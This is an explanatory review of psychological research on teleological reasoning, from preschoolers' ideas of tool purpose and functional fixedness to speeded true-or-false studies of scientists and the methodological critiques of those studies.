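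Some studies have found an interest in design at age three. DiYanni and Kelemen got three-year-olds to choose a fluffy object over a pestle for crushing cookies by telling them that the fluffy one was "made for" the job. This did not work with two-year-olds. Kelemen and Carey conclude that an explicit understanding of design develops between about four and six, with signs of it earlier. Truxaw (2006) doubts that much of the evidence from three- and four-year-olds is about design, since the children may be responding to any plausible goal the object could serve. The same doubt applies to the fluffy object, because a three-year-old could take "made for" as an adult's advice about which tool to use.

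In *Was It Designed To Do That?*, Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008) told preschoolers either a plausible function for an object or one that was possible but implausible. The children who heard the implausible function kept asking what the object was for, which Asher and Kemler Nelson take as a sign that the children were thinking about design. The children could also have been thinking about form, since a child might notice that the answer left some of the object's parts unexplained.

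### Learning a purpose from one demonstration

Children assign lasting purposes to tools well before they can reason about makers. In *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, Casler and Kelemen (2005) showed a pair of unfamiliar tools to 16 children at each of ages two, three and four. Either tool could turn on a light when pushed into a slot in a box, but the experimenter used only one to do it. She gave the other tool equal attention, let the children push it into a similar slot, and pointed out that the tools' ends were the same size. Then she asked which tool they needed to turn on the light and which to crush a cracker.

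The two-year-olds chose the demonstrated tool 77% of the time for the light and 31% for the cracker, though both tools suited both jobs. The four-year-olds chose it 86% and 23% of the time. The children still had this preference one to three days later, and they thought their teacher, who hadn't seen the demonstration, would need the same tools. In another experiment, four- and five-year-olds usually chose the demonstrated tool even when it was harder to reach or was in a tightly closed container.

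When the experimenter coloured in a triangle with one of two crayons, 88% of the two-year-olds asked for the other crayon, so they weren't copying everything she did. But they may then have chosen the other tool for the cracker because they wanted to try something new. Casler and Kelemen reply that a liking for novelty can't explain why the children went back to the familiar tool for the light. Still, a child could reasonably repeat what worked on an old job and experiment on a new one without believing that either tool had a purpose of its own.

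If the children did assign purposes to the tools, they based them on how the tools were used, because nobody told them who had made the tools or why. Casler and Kelemen see this as a forerunner of the adult idea of design. They assume the children were responding to a deliberate action, but they did not compare it with an accidental one.

### Functional fixedness

Knowing what a tool is for can make it harder to think of another use for it. Psychologists call this *functional fixedness*. In an experiment that Karl Duncker published in 1945, people had to attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The best solution was to use the box as a platform. People were less likely to think of this, and took longer to do so, when the box came full of tacks than when the tacks lay beside it.

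German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, reasoned that a child who thinks a box is for whatever its user wants should not show functional fixedness. They asked 60 children to help a toy bear get his toy down from a high shelf. The bear had building blocks, a box and various small objects, but a tower of blocks was too short unless it stood on the upturned box. Half of the children first saw the box holding the other objects, and half saw it empty.

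When the box was empty, the seven-year-olds who used it took 29 seconds on average and the five-year-olds took 56. When it was full, the seven-year-olds took 115 seconds and the five-year-olds only 45. Each condition had only ten children of each age, and not all of them solved the problem, but German and Defeyter also report two replications with 100 children in total. About 65% of the five-year-olds used the box whether or not it had been full. Among seven-year-olds, 89% used it when it had been empty and 18% when it had been full. The five-year-olds' better performance with the full box is surprising because younger children are usually worse at setting aside an obvious response.

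German and Defeyter explain the difference by saying that five-year-olds count any user's goal as an object's function, while older children hold to one intended function. Kelemen and Carey are not convinced, and report studies of three- to five-year-olds that found no correlation between fixedness and the tendency to go by the maker's purpose. They also cite a study by Defeyter in which children had to think of uses for things such as bricks. Seven-year-olds stuck to conventional uses more than five-year-olds did, but not when the instructions made clear that unusual uses were welcome, so older children may simply be more conventional.

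They may also know more about boxes, but that can't fully explain the difference. *Adaptations for Tool Use*, a summary from German's research centre, the CEP, reports that Defeyter and German (2003) found the same age difference with invented tools, whose functions none of the children knew beforehand.

Fixedness can also occur long before age seven. In a 2007 experiment described in a Macmillan textbook, Barrett, Davis and Needham gave children of 12 and 18 months a light box to switch on. The children managed it with an unfamiliar tool but failed when they had to use a spoon in a new way. One-year-olds are unlikely to be thinking about what the spoon's designer intended, so familiarity with a tool's ordinary use seems to be enough to cause fixedness.

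In *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, German and Barrett (2005) tested 29 Shuar aged 12 to 25 in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar live by hunting and gardening, and they might be less prone to fixedness because they have few specialised manufactured tools and put the ones they have to many uses. In one problem, participants had to bridge a toy river with a spoon, the only object long enough. Those who first saw the spoon in a cup of rice were slower to use it than those who saw it lying beside the cup. In a version of the box problem, people who had seen the box full took longer to pick it up, though the difference was only borderline, and they were no slower to finish.

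German and Barrett suggest that people everywhere may think of artifacts mainly in terms of what their designers intended. But a spoon's usual use is also its intended use, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made it harder for people to think of another use. It does give some evidence that fixedness doesn't depend on growing up around specialized tools such as olive pitters and staple guns.

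### When everybody changes the use

A use seems to count for more when a whole community adopts it than when only one person does, as when Jane exercised on Ben's clothes stretcher. In a 2007 study by Siegel and Callanan, adults and children heard about objects that somebody had made to trap bugs but that many people now used to collect raindrops. Both groups, even the five-year-olds, usually said the objects were for collecting raindrops.

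Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, describe this result and investigate it further. They told 800 adults about, for example, metal tubes that someone had made as drinking straws. Then everyone in the town agreed to use them only as wind chimes. Some participants rated statements about what the tubes were *for*, and others rated statements about *why* the tubes looked and felt as they did. On a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), the averages were:

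| | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What the object is for | 3.88 | 4.36 |
| What explains its features | 4.92 | 3.09 |

So people can accept that an object is for something without thinking that this purpose explains how it came to be the way it is. Wright's condition, that a thing must be there *because* of what it does, therefore fits their judgments about explanation better than it fits their everyday use of "for".

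Later experiments, again with hundreds of adults, tested what makes people accept a new purpose for an object. Participants accepted the purpose more when everybody in the town used the object that way, and also when everybody merely agreed that it should have that use. Acceptance rose most when the object worked well in its new use, from an average of 2.49 to 3.91. Joo and colleagues found that the object's physical suitability for the use made no reliable difference once they separated it from how well the object worked.

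The ratings tended to cluster at two levels, with some participants accepting the new purpose and others rejecting it. The many averages near the middle of the scale therefore reflect disagreement between participants more than weak opinions. Joo and colleagues consider the possibility that "for" has two meanings, one tied to the original intention and the other to current practice. If so, the children who told King Puppet that mountains are "to climb" may have been using the second meaning.

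### From intentions to purposes

Kelemen and Carey trace the idea of design to two abilities that appear in infancy, seeing people's actions as aimed at goals and grasping what objects can physically do. They think a child first sees a cup as a means to somebody's present goal, then as having a lasting function of its own, and finally as designed for that function. German's group likewise holds that children build their idea of an artifact's function from an understanding of goals and of how objects work. They mainly disagree about when children start to give the maker's goal more weight than the user's.

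The evidence on artifacts fits this shared view fairly well. For instance, people seldom concluded from Jane's lucky falls that the clothes stretcher was for exercising, even when the falls kept happening. But people make and use artifacts deliberately, so a child could learn to link artifacts with intentions wherever her idea of purpose came from. The results from the stories about Proles are harder for the theory to explain. The stories mention no maker, yet the children favoured the original function about as often for body parts as for artifacts. Kelemen acknowledges that her experiment can't show whether the children imagined an intention behind the body parts.

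Timing is also a difficulty for Kelemen and Carey's suggestion that children's growing knowledge of artifacts leads them to see purposes in nature. Four- and five-year-olds already say that clouds are made for something, at an age when, according to Matan and Carey, many are only beginning to care what the maker of a plate intended. These children may be thinking more like users than like designers. Kelemen's original account is compatible with this, because it proposes that infants first assume objects exist for people to use and only later come to believe that someone caused those objects to exist for a purpose.

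*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) argues for almost the reverse order, in which one-year-olds explain actions purely by their goals, and explanations by beliefs and desires develop out of this earlier system. The proposal is about actions, so it doesn't directly explain why a child would give a mountain a purpose. But if it is right, children must at first understand the "intention" from which Kelemen derives purpose as just an action directed at a goal, without thinking of a plan in anybody's mind.

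## Do educated adults and scientists accept purposes in nature when hurried?

In Kelemen's studies of pointy rocks, undergraduates chose a purpose-based explanation for nonliving things only 11% of the time. They may have outgrown the habit, as her early theory supposed. But nobody hurried them, so they may instead have had the same first thought as the seven-year-olds and then rejected it. To find out, psychologists need to know what adults think before they have time to reconsider.

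### Judging sentences against the clock

The usual method is *speeded judgment*. Participants read a sentence such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" and have a few seconds, commonly 3.2, to say whether it is true or false. Other participants judge the same sentences without a time limit, and the researchers compare how many sentences each group accepts.

The method relies on *dual-process* theories of thinking, which hold that people often reach an answer quickly and without effort, then sometimes correct it by thinking more slowly. For example, a British tourist in Paris knows that the nearest cars will come from her left, and she looks that way if she stops to think. But when she is running for a bus, she is more likely to look right, as she has done since childhood, because it takes a moment's attention to hold back the old habit.

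If educated adults suppress purpose-based explanations in this way, they should accept more of them when hurried. If they no longer find such explanations plausible, time should make little difference. They could even accept fewer when hurried, if they usually think of a physical cause first and only later remember hearing, say, that trees give us our oxygen.

The 3.2-second limit includes reading time. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about two seconds to read the sentence about trees, which leaves little more than a second to decide.

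People in a hurry also make careless mistakes. Researchers therefore mix the *test sentences*, which state unwarranted purposes, with *control sentences* that are plainly true or plainly false. The table gives an example of each kind. All the examples except the one about trees come from the Teleological Beliefs Scale, a later set of sentences that follows much the same pattern.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct answer |
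|---|---|---|
| Test: unwarranted purpose | Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe | False |
| Control: true purpose | Alarm clocks beep in order to wake people up | True |
| Control: false purpose | Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark | False |
| Control: true cause | Fireworks explode because gunpowder ignites when a fuse is lit | True |
| Control: false cause | Pebbles have rounded edges because they are little | False |

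Participants can't get all the controls right by accepting every purpose, which fails on the doorbells, or by rejecting every purpose, which fails on the alarm clocks. If hurried people make many more mistakes on the test sentences but only a few more on the controls, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

### Students and the heat of the sun

Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good or bad explanations. One test sentence was "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Warmth does nurture life, but the sun gave off heat long before life existed, so the sentence fails Wright's condition. One control was the false physical explanation "hills form because floodwater freezes".

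The experimenters showed the sentences to groups of students on an overhead screen, and the students ticked their answers on a sheet. One group saw each sentence for 3.2 seconds, another saw it for five seconds, and a third had no time limit. The deadline was not strict, because students could still tick a box after the sentence disappeared. In later studies, a computer usually stopped accepting answers when time ran out.

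Hurried students accepted 61% of the unwarranted purposes, while unhurried students accepted 52%. General carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra acceptance, because the unhurried group made more mistakes on the controls. This difference in control errors did not recur in a second experiment, in which Kelemen and Rosset also looked at scientific knowledge, religious beliefs and inhibition.

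The nine-point difference is modest, though, and students with unlimited time still accepted 52% of the unwarranted purposes. On the dual-process account, these are answers the students didn't correct. Perhaps they didn't know enough to correct them, or perhaps they had thought about the matter and believed that the sun shines for the sake of life. Either way, most of the acceptance in this experiment would have occurred without time pressure.

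Acceptance was also far higher than in the studies of pointy rocks, perhaps partly because of how the question was asked. Kelemen and Rosset's students saw one explanation at a time instead of choosing between two, so a student who couldn't think of a better one had nothing to compare it with. The benefits were also more familiar, since people know that living things need warmth but few have considered what a pointy rock does for an itchy animal.

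### Eighty physical scientists

Undergraduates are not ideal for testing whether people still tend to explain nature by purposes after learning the actual causes, because many undergraduates may not have learned them. Physical scientists are a harder test, since they know more about natural causes than most people and their profession rejects purposes as explanations of natural phenomena.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, recruited 80 physical scientists from highly ranked American universities. The scientists included physicists, chemists and geographers, according to Jarrett (2012), in *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*, an article for the British Psychological Society about the study when it first appeared online. The researchers also tested 179 students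 and 49 community members of about the same age as the scientists. Without the community group, age could have explained a difference between scientists and students.

Everyone judged 30 test sentences and 70 control sentences as true or false. Half of the scientists had 3.2 seconds for each sentence, and the other half had no time limit. The researchers divided the students and community members between the same two conditions.

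The hurried scientists accepted 29% of the test sentences, and the unhurried scientists accepted 15%. Out of 30 sentences, that is nearly nine against four or five. Both figures are low by comparison with other people's. Averaged over the two conditions, the groups accepted the following shares:

| Group | Participants | Test sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scientists | 80 | 22% |
| Community members | 49 | 47% |
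| Students | 179 | 51% |

The effect of time pressure did not differ reliably among the three groups. With the groups combined, it raised errors by 14 percentage points on the test sentences and by three points on the controls. The scientists, like the others, remained highly accurate on the controls.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston conclude that explaining things by purposes is a "cognitive default", which people fall back on when they can't think carefully. In a passage that Jarrett quotes, they write that the tendency "gets masked rather than replaced", even in people whose training should work against it most strongly. The results support some masking, since scientists accepted about twice as many purposes when they had less time. If adults arrived at purposes only after reflection, they would accept fewer when hurried.

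But the scientists' results suggest that masking is only part of what happens. If scientific training only helped people to correct a first answer slowly, a limit of 3.2 seconds would have brought the scientists close to everybody else. Instead, hurried scientists accepted 29%, far below the 47% and 51% that the other groups averaged with half of their members unhurried. Whatever separates scientists from other people on this test therefore works within about three seconds, including reading time. Scientists may have become very quick at dismissing purposes, or many of the purposes may never have seemed right to them. In the second case, something has replaced part of the tendency as well as masking it.

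### Humanities scholars

Scientific training may not explain why the scientists accepted fewer test sentences than the students did. In a second study, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston found no difference between the scientists and humanities scholars in their acceptance of purposes. Like the scientists, the humanities scholars accepted fewer test sentences than the students did, and accepted more under time pressure than without it.

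The researchers take this to mean that a long education of any kind makes people less likely to accept unwarranted purposes, and that becoming a scientist has no further effect. This is surprising, since one would expect a chemist to know more than a historian about why natural things happen. The relevant knowledge may be fairly basic, and most academics may have it. A physical scientist's expertise may also be of little use with some of the sentences, because a physicist who studies magnets has no professional reason to know much about trees.

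Comparing professors with students cannot show whether education caused the lower acceptance, because it cannot separate what people learned from what they were like beforehand. Those who became professors may already have been more reflective or more skeptical at eighteen than their classmates. The groups may also have differed in religious belief, which matters because Jarrett reports that scientists who believed in God or in a living Mother Nature accepted more purposes than most.

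### What "default" can mean when scientists reject 71%

In its announcement of the study, *Even scientists look for purpose in nature, BU psychologist concludes*, Boston University said that scientists from places such as Harvard and MIT "cannot escape a deep-seated belief" in natural purposes. Yet the hurried scientists rejected 71% of the purposes in the experiment, taking about three seconds for each, so most of their answers went against any such belief.

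"Default" could mean several things weaker than a belief of that kind. One is that a purpose *seems* right at first for every sentence, and that scientists usually correct themselves even in 3.2 seconds. Another is that a purpose seems right for a minority of sentences, and that scientists correct about half of those if they have time.

The percentages alone can't settle which is true. Suppose that a certain share of the test sentences seem true at first, that participants then correct some of them, and that nobody accepts a sentence through carelessness. The share they accept is then the share that seemed true, multiplied by the fraction they failed to correct. Many combinations give the same 29% and 15%:

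| Share of purposes that seem true at first | Corrected within 3.2 seconds | Corrected with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 85% |
| 50% | 42% | 70% |
| 29% | none | 48% |

If the top row is right, purposes are a default in a strong sense, and scientists overcome them very quickly. The bottom row implies that most of the purposes never tempt scientists, and that the default is limited to some especially plausible ones. To tell which row is right, researchers would need to know what happens well before 3.2 seconds, but people can hardly read the sentences any faster than that.

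An average also doesn't show which scientists accepted which sentences. Nearly every hurried scientist might have accepted the same nine, perhaps ones about familiar benefits such as oxygen from trees. Or a few scientists might have accepted almost all of the sentences while the rest accepted hardly any. The first pattern would fit a default in human thinking much better than the second, in which a minority of scientists would hold unusual views.

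The comparison fairly directly supports the narrower claim that time pressure changes a scientist's answer from "false" to "true" on about one test sentence in seven. Even this is an inference about individuals from groups, because the hurried and unhurried scientists were different people.

The scientists judged explanations given to them rather than explaining trees or the sun in their own words. Like the children's choices about rocks, their answers are better evidence of which explanations people accept than of which ones they would come up with on their own.

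Hurried adults may also accept purposes because explanations by purpose take less mental effort than other kinds. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) cite the effect of speed as evidence for this possibility. Everyone knows that animals breathe oxygen, so the sentence about trees is easy to make sense of, but it takes more knowledge to recall that trees release oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, the process by which they use sunlight to make food. On this reading, a hurried chemist accepts the purpose because it is quick to grasp and sounds reasonable, and she need not have kept any childhood belief about nature.

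### Later experiments

The effect of speed has been fairly easy to reproduce. Rottman and colleagues (2017) found it among adults in China. Roberts, Wastell and Polito (2020), in *Teleology and the intentions of supernatural agents*, found an even larger effect among undergraduates. Under time pressure, the students' errors rose by about 19 points on the test sentences and by three to four points on the controls. One of Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments appears to be an exception.

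In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) also found this effect while testing whether people who readily see purposes also judge others by the results of their actions, for example by condemning someone who poisons a friend by accident. They found only limited support for that link. In their first study, 157 students at Northeastern University judged nine unwarranted purposes and 21 control sentences. Some had two seconds to answer, while others had to wait ten seconds before answering. The hurried students accepted an average of 5.86 of the nine purposes (about 65%), and the delayed students accepted 4.52 (about 50%).

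This compares people in a hurry with people made to wait, so part of the difference may come from the waiting. Without the delay, the second group might have answered sooner and accepted more purposes. The compulsory ten-second pause gave them plenty of time to correct an answer if they had a reason to, yet they still accepted half of the purposes, much as Kelemen and Rosset's unhurried students had 16 years before.

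Before the main tasks, some of the students read a brief text about what teleology is and when it is appropriate, then thought up purposes for things such as candle wicks and corn husks. Davenport and Coley meant this to make them more inclined to accept purposes. Instead, these students accepted an average of 4.66 of the nine unwarranted purposes, while students who had read an unrelated text accepted 5.55. Davenport and Coley suspect that the lesson worked as a warning. It reduced acceptance by about 0.9, which is not far from the difference of 1.3 between the delayed and hurried students, and the effect of time pressure did not depend reliably on which text the students had read. Unhurried people therefore seem to accept at least some unwarranted purposes because nobody has pointed out the mistake to them.

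Davenport and Coley do not report how the time limit affected the control sentences. This omission is unfortunate because Roberts, Handley and Polito had already reproduced the rise in two more samples in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* (2022), and argued that haste makes people accept false sentences in general.

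## Do true-or-false sentence tests measure a belief in purpose?

A student who hurriedly answers "true" to "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" may be revealing a belief she usually suppresses, or she may have misread the sentence, leaned toward "true" because it was the easier answer, or meant only that oxygen from trees helps animals breathe. Speeded judgments are evidence of hidden beliefs only if researchers can rule out these other explanations. Roberts, Handley and Polito argue in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* that researchers have not ruled them out.

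The researchers tested the method in two preregistered studies, publishing their predictions in advance. The first had 273 native English speakers, recruited online, and the second had 250 psychology students at an Australian university. Everyone judged 98 sentences as true or false. Some people had 3.2 seconds per sentence before the computer moved on, and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which had seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, Emily's father has three daughters, the first two are named April and May, and people have to name the third. Many people first think of June, but the answer is Emily.

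### Unequal exclusions

Researchers who use speeded judgment usually discard the answers of people who do badly on the control sentences, since they may not have been paying attention. They also discard the answers of people under time pressure who let too many test sentences time out. The cutoffs vary widely, and the required score on the controls has ranged from 25% in an early study to more than 80% in the study of physical scientists.

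Roberts, Handley and Polito used strict rules of this kind. Everyone had to get 80% of the controls right, and hurried people also had to answer 75% of the test sentences in time. In the first study, these rules excluded 62 of the 162 hurried people and 11 of the 111 unhurried ones. Among the students, they excluded 76 of the 125 hurried people and 6 of the 125 unhurried ones.

Experimenters assign people to conditions at random so that the groups will be alike. Excluding three-fifths of one group and a twentieth of the other can undo this. Roberts and colleagues had the same problem in their 2020 study. They assigned three people to the hurried condition for every two in the unhurried one, but ended up with 34 hurried participants and 54 unhurried ones.

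The exclusions could have biased the results in either direction. Reflective people might run out of time, which would leave a larger share of impulsive people in the hurried group and inflate its acceptance of purposes. Or impulsive people might fail the controls, which would have the opposite effect. The reflection test scores fit the second possibility. In the first study, the excluded people solved an average of 2.4 puzzles and the others 3.6. Among the students, the averages were 2.9 and 3.7. People who solve fewer of these puzzles also tend to accept more unwarranted purposes, so the exclusions probably lowered acceptance in the hurried group.

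This problem therefore can't account for the original finding, and the real effect of time pressure may be larger than the published one. But people who solve few puzzles also tend to make more mistakes on false control sentences, so the exclusions probably reduced the measured effect on those sentences too.

Davenport and Coley avoided much of this problem. They excluded people mainly for misunderstanding what had happened in a story, and everyone answered those comprehension questions without a time limit. They kept 72 hurried and 85 delayed students, and the hurried students still accepted more purposes.

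### The wrong controls

Researchers had usually compared the test sentences with the average of all the control sentences, both true and false. But people who are short of time may lean toward answering "true", a tendency psychologists call *yes-saying*, and there is earlier evidence that people do this more when their minds are busy. Yes-saying would produce more errors on the false controls and fewer on the true ones, so the two changes would partly cancel out in the average. Since the test sentences are also supposed to be false, Roberts, Handley and Polito argue that researchers should compare them with the false controls alone.

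The table shows the percentage of correct answers in their two studies, after exclusions. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the hurried and unhurried averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Kind of sentence | First study: no limit | First study: 3.2 seconds | *d* | Students: no limit | Students: 3.2 seconds | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 62% | 45% | 0.79 | 61% | 40% | 0.96 |
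| False controls | 95% | 86% | 1.03 | 95% | 85% | 1.48 |
| True controls | 95% | 90% | 0.78 | 91% | 89% | 0.32 |

Time pressure had a larger standardized effect on the false controls than on the test sentences in both studies. Roberts, Handley and Polito conclude that time pressure makes people accept false statements in general. One absurd false control said that people smoke in order to get lung cancer. Nobody takes a hurried "true" to that sentence as evidence that people secretly believe it, so the researchers ask why the same answer to a sentence about trees should be evidence of a secret belief about nature.

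A tendency to answer "true" can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised hurried people's scores on the true control sentences, and those scores fell slightly. Hurried people seem to make more mistakes of every kind and also to lean somewhat toward "true".

### Why the choice of scale matters

The table also has a result that favors Kelemen. In the first study, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on the test sentences and by only 9 on the false controls, though the drop was larger on the false controls when measured by *d*.

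Odds give the same ranking as *d*. Unhurried people wrongly accepted 38% of the test sentences, which is odds of 38 to 62, or about 0.61. Hurried people accepted 55%, which is odds of about 1.22, so the odds doubled. For the false controls, acceptance rose from 5% to 14%, and the odds rose from about 0.05 to 0.16, which is a threefold increase. (Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which rose by 0.69 for the test sentences and 1.13 for the false controls.)

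Which scale is right depends on how time pressure affects people's answers. Suppose people answer "true" when a sentence's plausibility passes a certain threshold, and time pressure might simply lower that threshold. Many test sentences are fairly plausible and would fall just below the original threshold, while most false controls would fall far below it. Lowering the threshold would therefore raise acceptance of test sentences much more than acceptance of false controls, even if purposes had no special appeal. If this is what happens, log-odds are a sensible scale. A shift large enough to triple the odds of accepting false controls should then have raised acceptance of the test sentences from 38% to about 65%. It rose to 55%, which is less than this account predicts.

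Suppose instead that hurried people fail to take in some sentences and guess. To produce their scores on the true and false controls, they would have to guess on about 16% of sentences and answer "true" on about 63% of those guesses. Guessing at the same rates on the test sentences would raise acceptance only from 38% to 42%. Acceptance actually rose to 55%, so on this account most of the rise needs another explanation, and a suppressed belief in purposes is an obvious candidate.

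The students' results are also inconclusive. They accepted 60% of the test sentences when hurried, but the threshold account predicts 68% and the guessing account predicts 44%.

Relying on *d* is also a problem because scores on the false controls varied little from person to person, and dividing by a small spread gives a large *d*. The spread was small partly because the researchers had excluded everyone who scored below 80% on the controls. They had no such rule for accuracy on the test sentences, about which people disagree, so those scores were spread more than twice as widely.

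Roberts, Handley and Polito also report that the effect of time pressure differed reliably between test sentences and false controls, and they take this as support for their conclusion. But they analyzed accuracy scores, and accuracy fell by more percentage points on the test sentences. The reliable difference therefore seems to be this larger fall, which Kelemen's theory predicts.

A fair comparison needs false control sentences that unhurried people accept about as often as the test sentences. These could be common misconceptions about physical causes, such as the idea that summer is hot because the Earth is then closer to the sun. If unhurried people accepted both kinds of sentence 38% of the time, the kind that rose more under time pressure would show the larger increase in both percentage points and odds. The sentences would also have to be about equally long and familiar, and researchers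 would have to report the results with and without the excluded participants. If acceptance of the purposes then rose more than acceptance of the misconceptions, a general tendency to accept plausible falsehoods could not easily explain the difference.

### Rejecting a purpose takes no longer

If people think of a purpose first and then have to overcome that idea, they should take longer to reject a test sentence than to accept one. Roberts, Handley and Polito checked this with the people who had no time limit. In the first study, these participants took an average of 4.46 seconds to reject a sentence and 4.35 seconds to accept one. The students took 4.81 seconds to reject one and 4.90 to accept one. Neither difference was reliable.

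The averages could have been misleading if people tended to accept the sentences that took longest to read. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only sentences that about half the people had accepted, and again found no reliable difference.

They suggest that a purpose and a physical cause can come to mind at the same time, and that an educated adult may find both equally convincing. She would then not need special effort to reject the purpose, and time pressure would not necessarily make her accept it. This keeps part of Kelemen's theory, because the adult still finds the purpose attractive.

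The response times are some evidence against a slow, laborious correction, but they can't rule out a quick one. They include time spent reading the sentence, and they vary so much that either study could easily have missed a delay of a quarter of a second. People with no deadline may also reconsider sentences that they end up accepting. Still, anyone who says that adults *must* work to reject purposes should be able to show that doing so takes extra time, and these studies did not find that it does.

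### What an answer of "true" can mean

Even a careful answer of "true" may not express an unwarranted belief, because some of the test sentences may be true. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, experts could not settle whether three of the sentences that scientists accepted were true. A scientist who accepts one of these may just be taking a side in the dispute. Three sentences out of 30 could add up to ten percentage points to a person's score, which matters when unhurried scientists accepted only 15%. Disputed sentences are less of a problem for measuring the effect of time pressure, because the hurried and unhurried groups judged the same ones.

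The same problem arose in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024), which surveyed British adults about the coronavirus in May 2020. Seven statements attributed a purpose to the virus, such as that it spreads through the population in order to infect new hosts. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), the median score for these statements was 4.47. But natural selection does favor viruses that infect new hosts, so a biologist could agree with the statement about new hosts without believing that the virus has a purpose.

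The researchers acknowledge this reading but doubt that it was common, partly because people who attributed human qualities to animals and objects agreed with the statements more. But that correlation was weak (0.14 on one questionnaire and 0.19 on another), so it can't show what most people meant.

The wording of the test sentences is also ambiguous. The phrase "so that" may be neutral between living and nonliving things, as Kelemen intended, but it can introduce either a purpose, as in "she left early so that she could catch the train", or a result, as in "it rained all night, so that the river flooded". A person who takes "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" to mean "with the result that animals can breathe" is right to accept it.

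"In order to" is much harder than "so that" to read as introducing a result. The test sentences that Roberts and his colleagues quote from their scale use "in order to", as in "Rocks roll downhill in order to come to rest at the bottom". Unhurried people still accepted about 38% of the sentences on that scale, so the ambiguity of "so that" probably doesn't explain most of the acceptance. People may still use purpose words loosely, for example to express how living things depend on their surroundings.

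Roberts (2024), in *Teleological beliefs about biological and nonbiological natural entities*, found that people who attribute intentions to nature accept more purposes, but only when the parts of the sentence are causally related. For example, oxygen from trees really does allow animals to breathe. Someone who reads "so that" as "with the result that" would also need the causal relationship to be real, but that reading doesn't explain why attributing intentions to nature would matter. The finding therefore suggests that at least some people mean more than a result when they accept these sentences.

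The answers on offer can also misrepresent what people think. A forced choice, like the one about pointy rocks, shows which answer people prefer but not whether they find either convincing. A true-or-false question lets people reject an explanation outright, but it gives firm and weak beliefs the same score. Davenport and Coley worried that two answers captured too little of the variation between people, so their second study offered six, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A graded scale can distinguish someone who strongly agrees that the sun shines for our benefit from someone who only slightly agrees, but it doesn't show what either of them takes the sentence to mean.

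### The Teleological Beliefs Scale

Researchers used to put together their own sets of sentences, which made their results hard to compare. Roberts, Handley and Polito introduced a standard set, the Teleological Beliefs Scale, in *The Design Stance, Intentional Stance, and Teleological Beliefs* (2021). They based it on sentences from Kelemen's studies. A person's score is the share of the 28 test sentences they accept. The 2024 pandemic study introduced a short form that keeps all 28 test sentences but drops 50 of the control sentences.

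| Kind of sentence | Full scale | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Test: living things | 14 | 14 |
| Test: nonliving things | 14 | 14 |
| Control: false cause | 25 | 5 |
| Control: false purpose | 10 | 5 |
| Control: true cause | 25 | 5 |
| Control: true purpose | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 48 |

Both versions are reliable in the sense that people who accept some of the test sentences tend to accept others. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, is normally between 0 and 1. It was 0.89 for the full scale in the first speeded study and 0.93 for the short form. These values are high, but alpha rises with the number of sentences. With 28 sentences, an alpha of 0.93 requires an average correlation of only about 0.3 between pairs of sentences.

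A high alpha also doesn't show why a person's answers are consistent. She may accept many of the sentences because she believes nature has purposes, or because she reads "in order to" loosely, doesn't know the physical causes, or answers carelessly.

Carelessness or gullibility may account for part of the score. In the two speeded studies, people who accepted more test sentences got fewer false controls right, with correlations of –0.59 and –0.62. Time pressure explains some of this, because the figures combine hurried and unhurried people, and hurrying increased both kinds of error. In the pandemic study, which had no time limit and excluded people who did badly on the controls, the correlation was only –0.24.

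A habit of answering "true" is a less likely explanation of people's scores. Someone with that habit would accept the test sentences and also do very well on the true controls. But in both speeded studies, people who accepted more test sentences did slightly worse on the true controls, and in the pandemic study there was no relationship between the two.

Roberts and colleagues checked the short form by comparing religious and nonreligious people, who should differ if the scale measures a belief in purpose. Among the 289 people whose answers they analyzed, the religious accepted 48% of the test sentences and the nonreligious 38%. Both groups got 98% of the controls right, which is good evidence that the score reflects something besides general accuracy. But the groups could also differ in how they read the sentences or in what they have learned about nature, and the comparison can't separate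 these possibilities from a difference in belief.

The short form would be a poor choice for speeded judgment. It has only ten false controls, and unhurried people almost never accept them, so it has few of the moderately plausible false sentences that a fair comparison needs. Also, if all the test sentences are false, then 38 of the 48 sentences are false. People who expect a more even mix may accept some doubtful sentences to balance their answers.

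### Replies and alternatives

Kelemen's research group does not seem to have published a reply. The list on its website, Child Cognition Lab's *Publications* (2013, updated May 2026), includes no title that suggests one. Most of its recent papers are about teaching science to children and people's attitudes to nature. Other researchers have also paid the criticism little attention. Macquarie University's record of *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* shows one citation in Scopus.

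Roberts, Handley and Polito propose a test that doesn't depend on a deadline. It uses the *belief bias* effect, in which people judge whether an argument is logically valid more slowly and less accurately when its logic conflicts with their beliefs. One example is the argument that everything that helps animals exists in order to help them, rain helps animals, and therefore rain exists in order to help animals. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. A person who completely disbelieves the conclusion should be slow to call the argument valid, or get it wrong. If she says she disbelieves the conclusion but has no such difficulty, part of her may find it believable.

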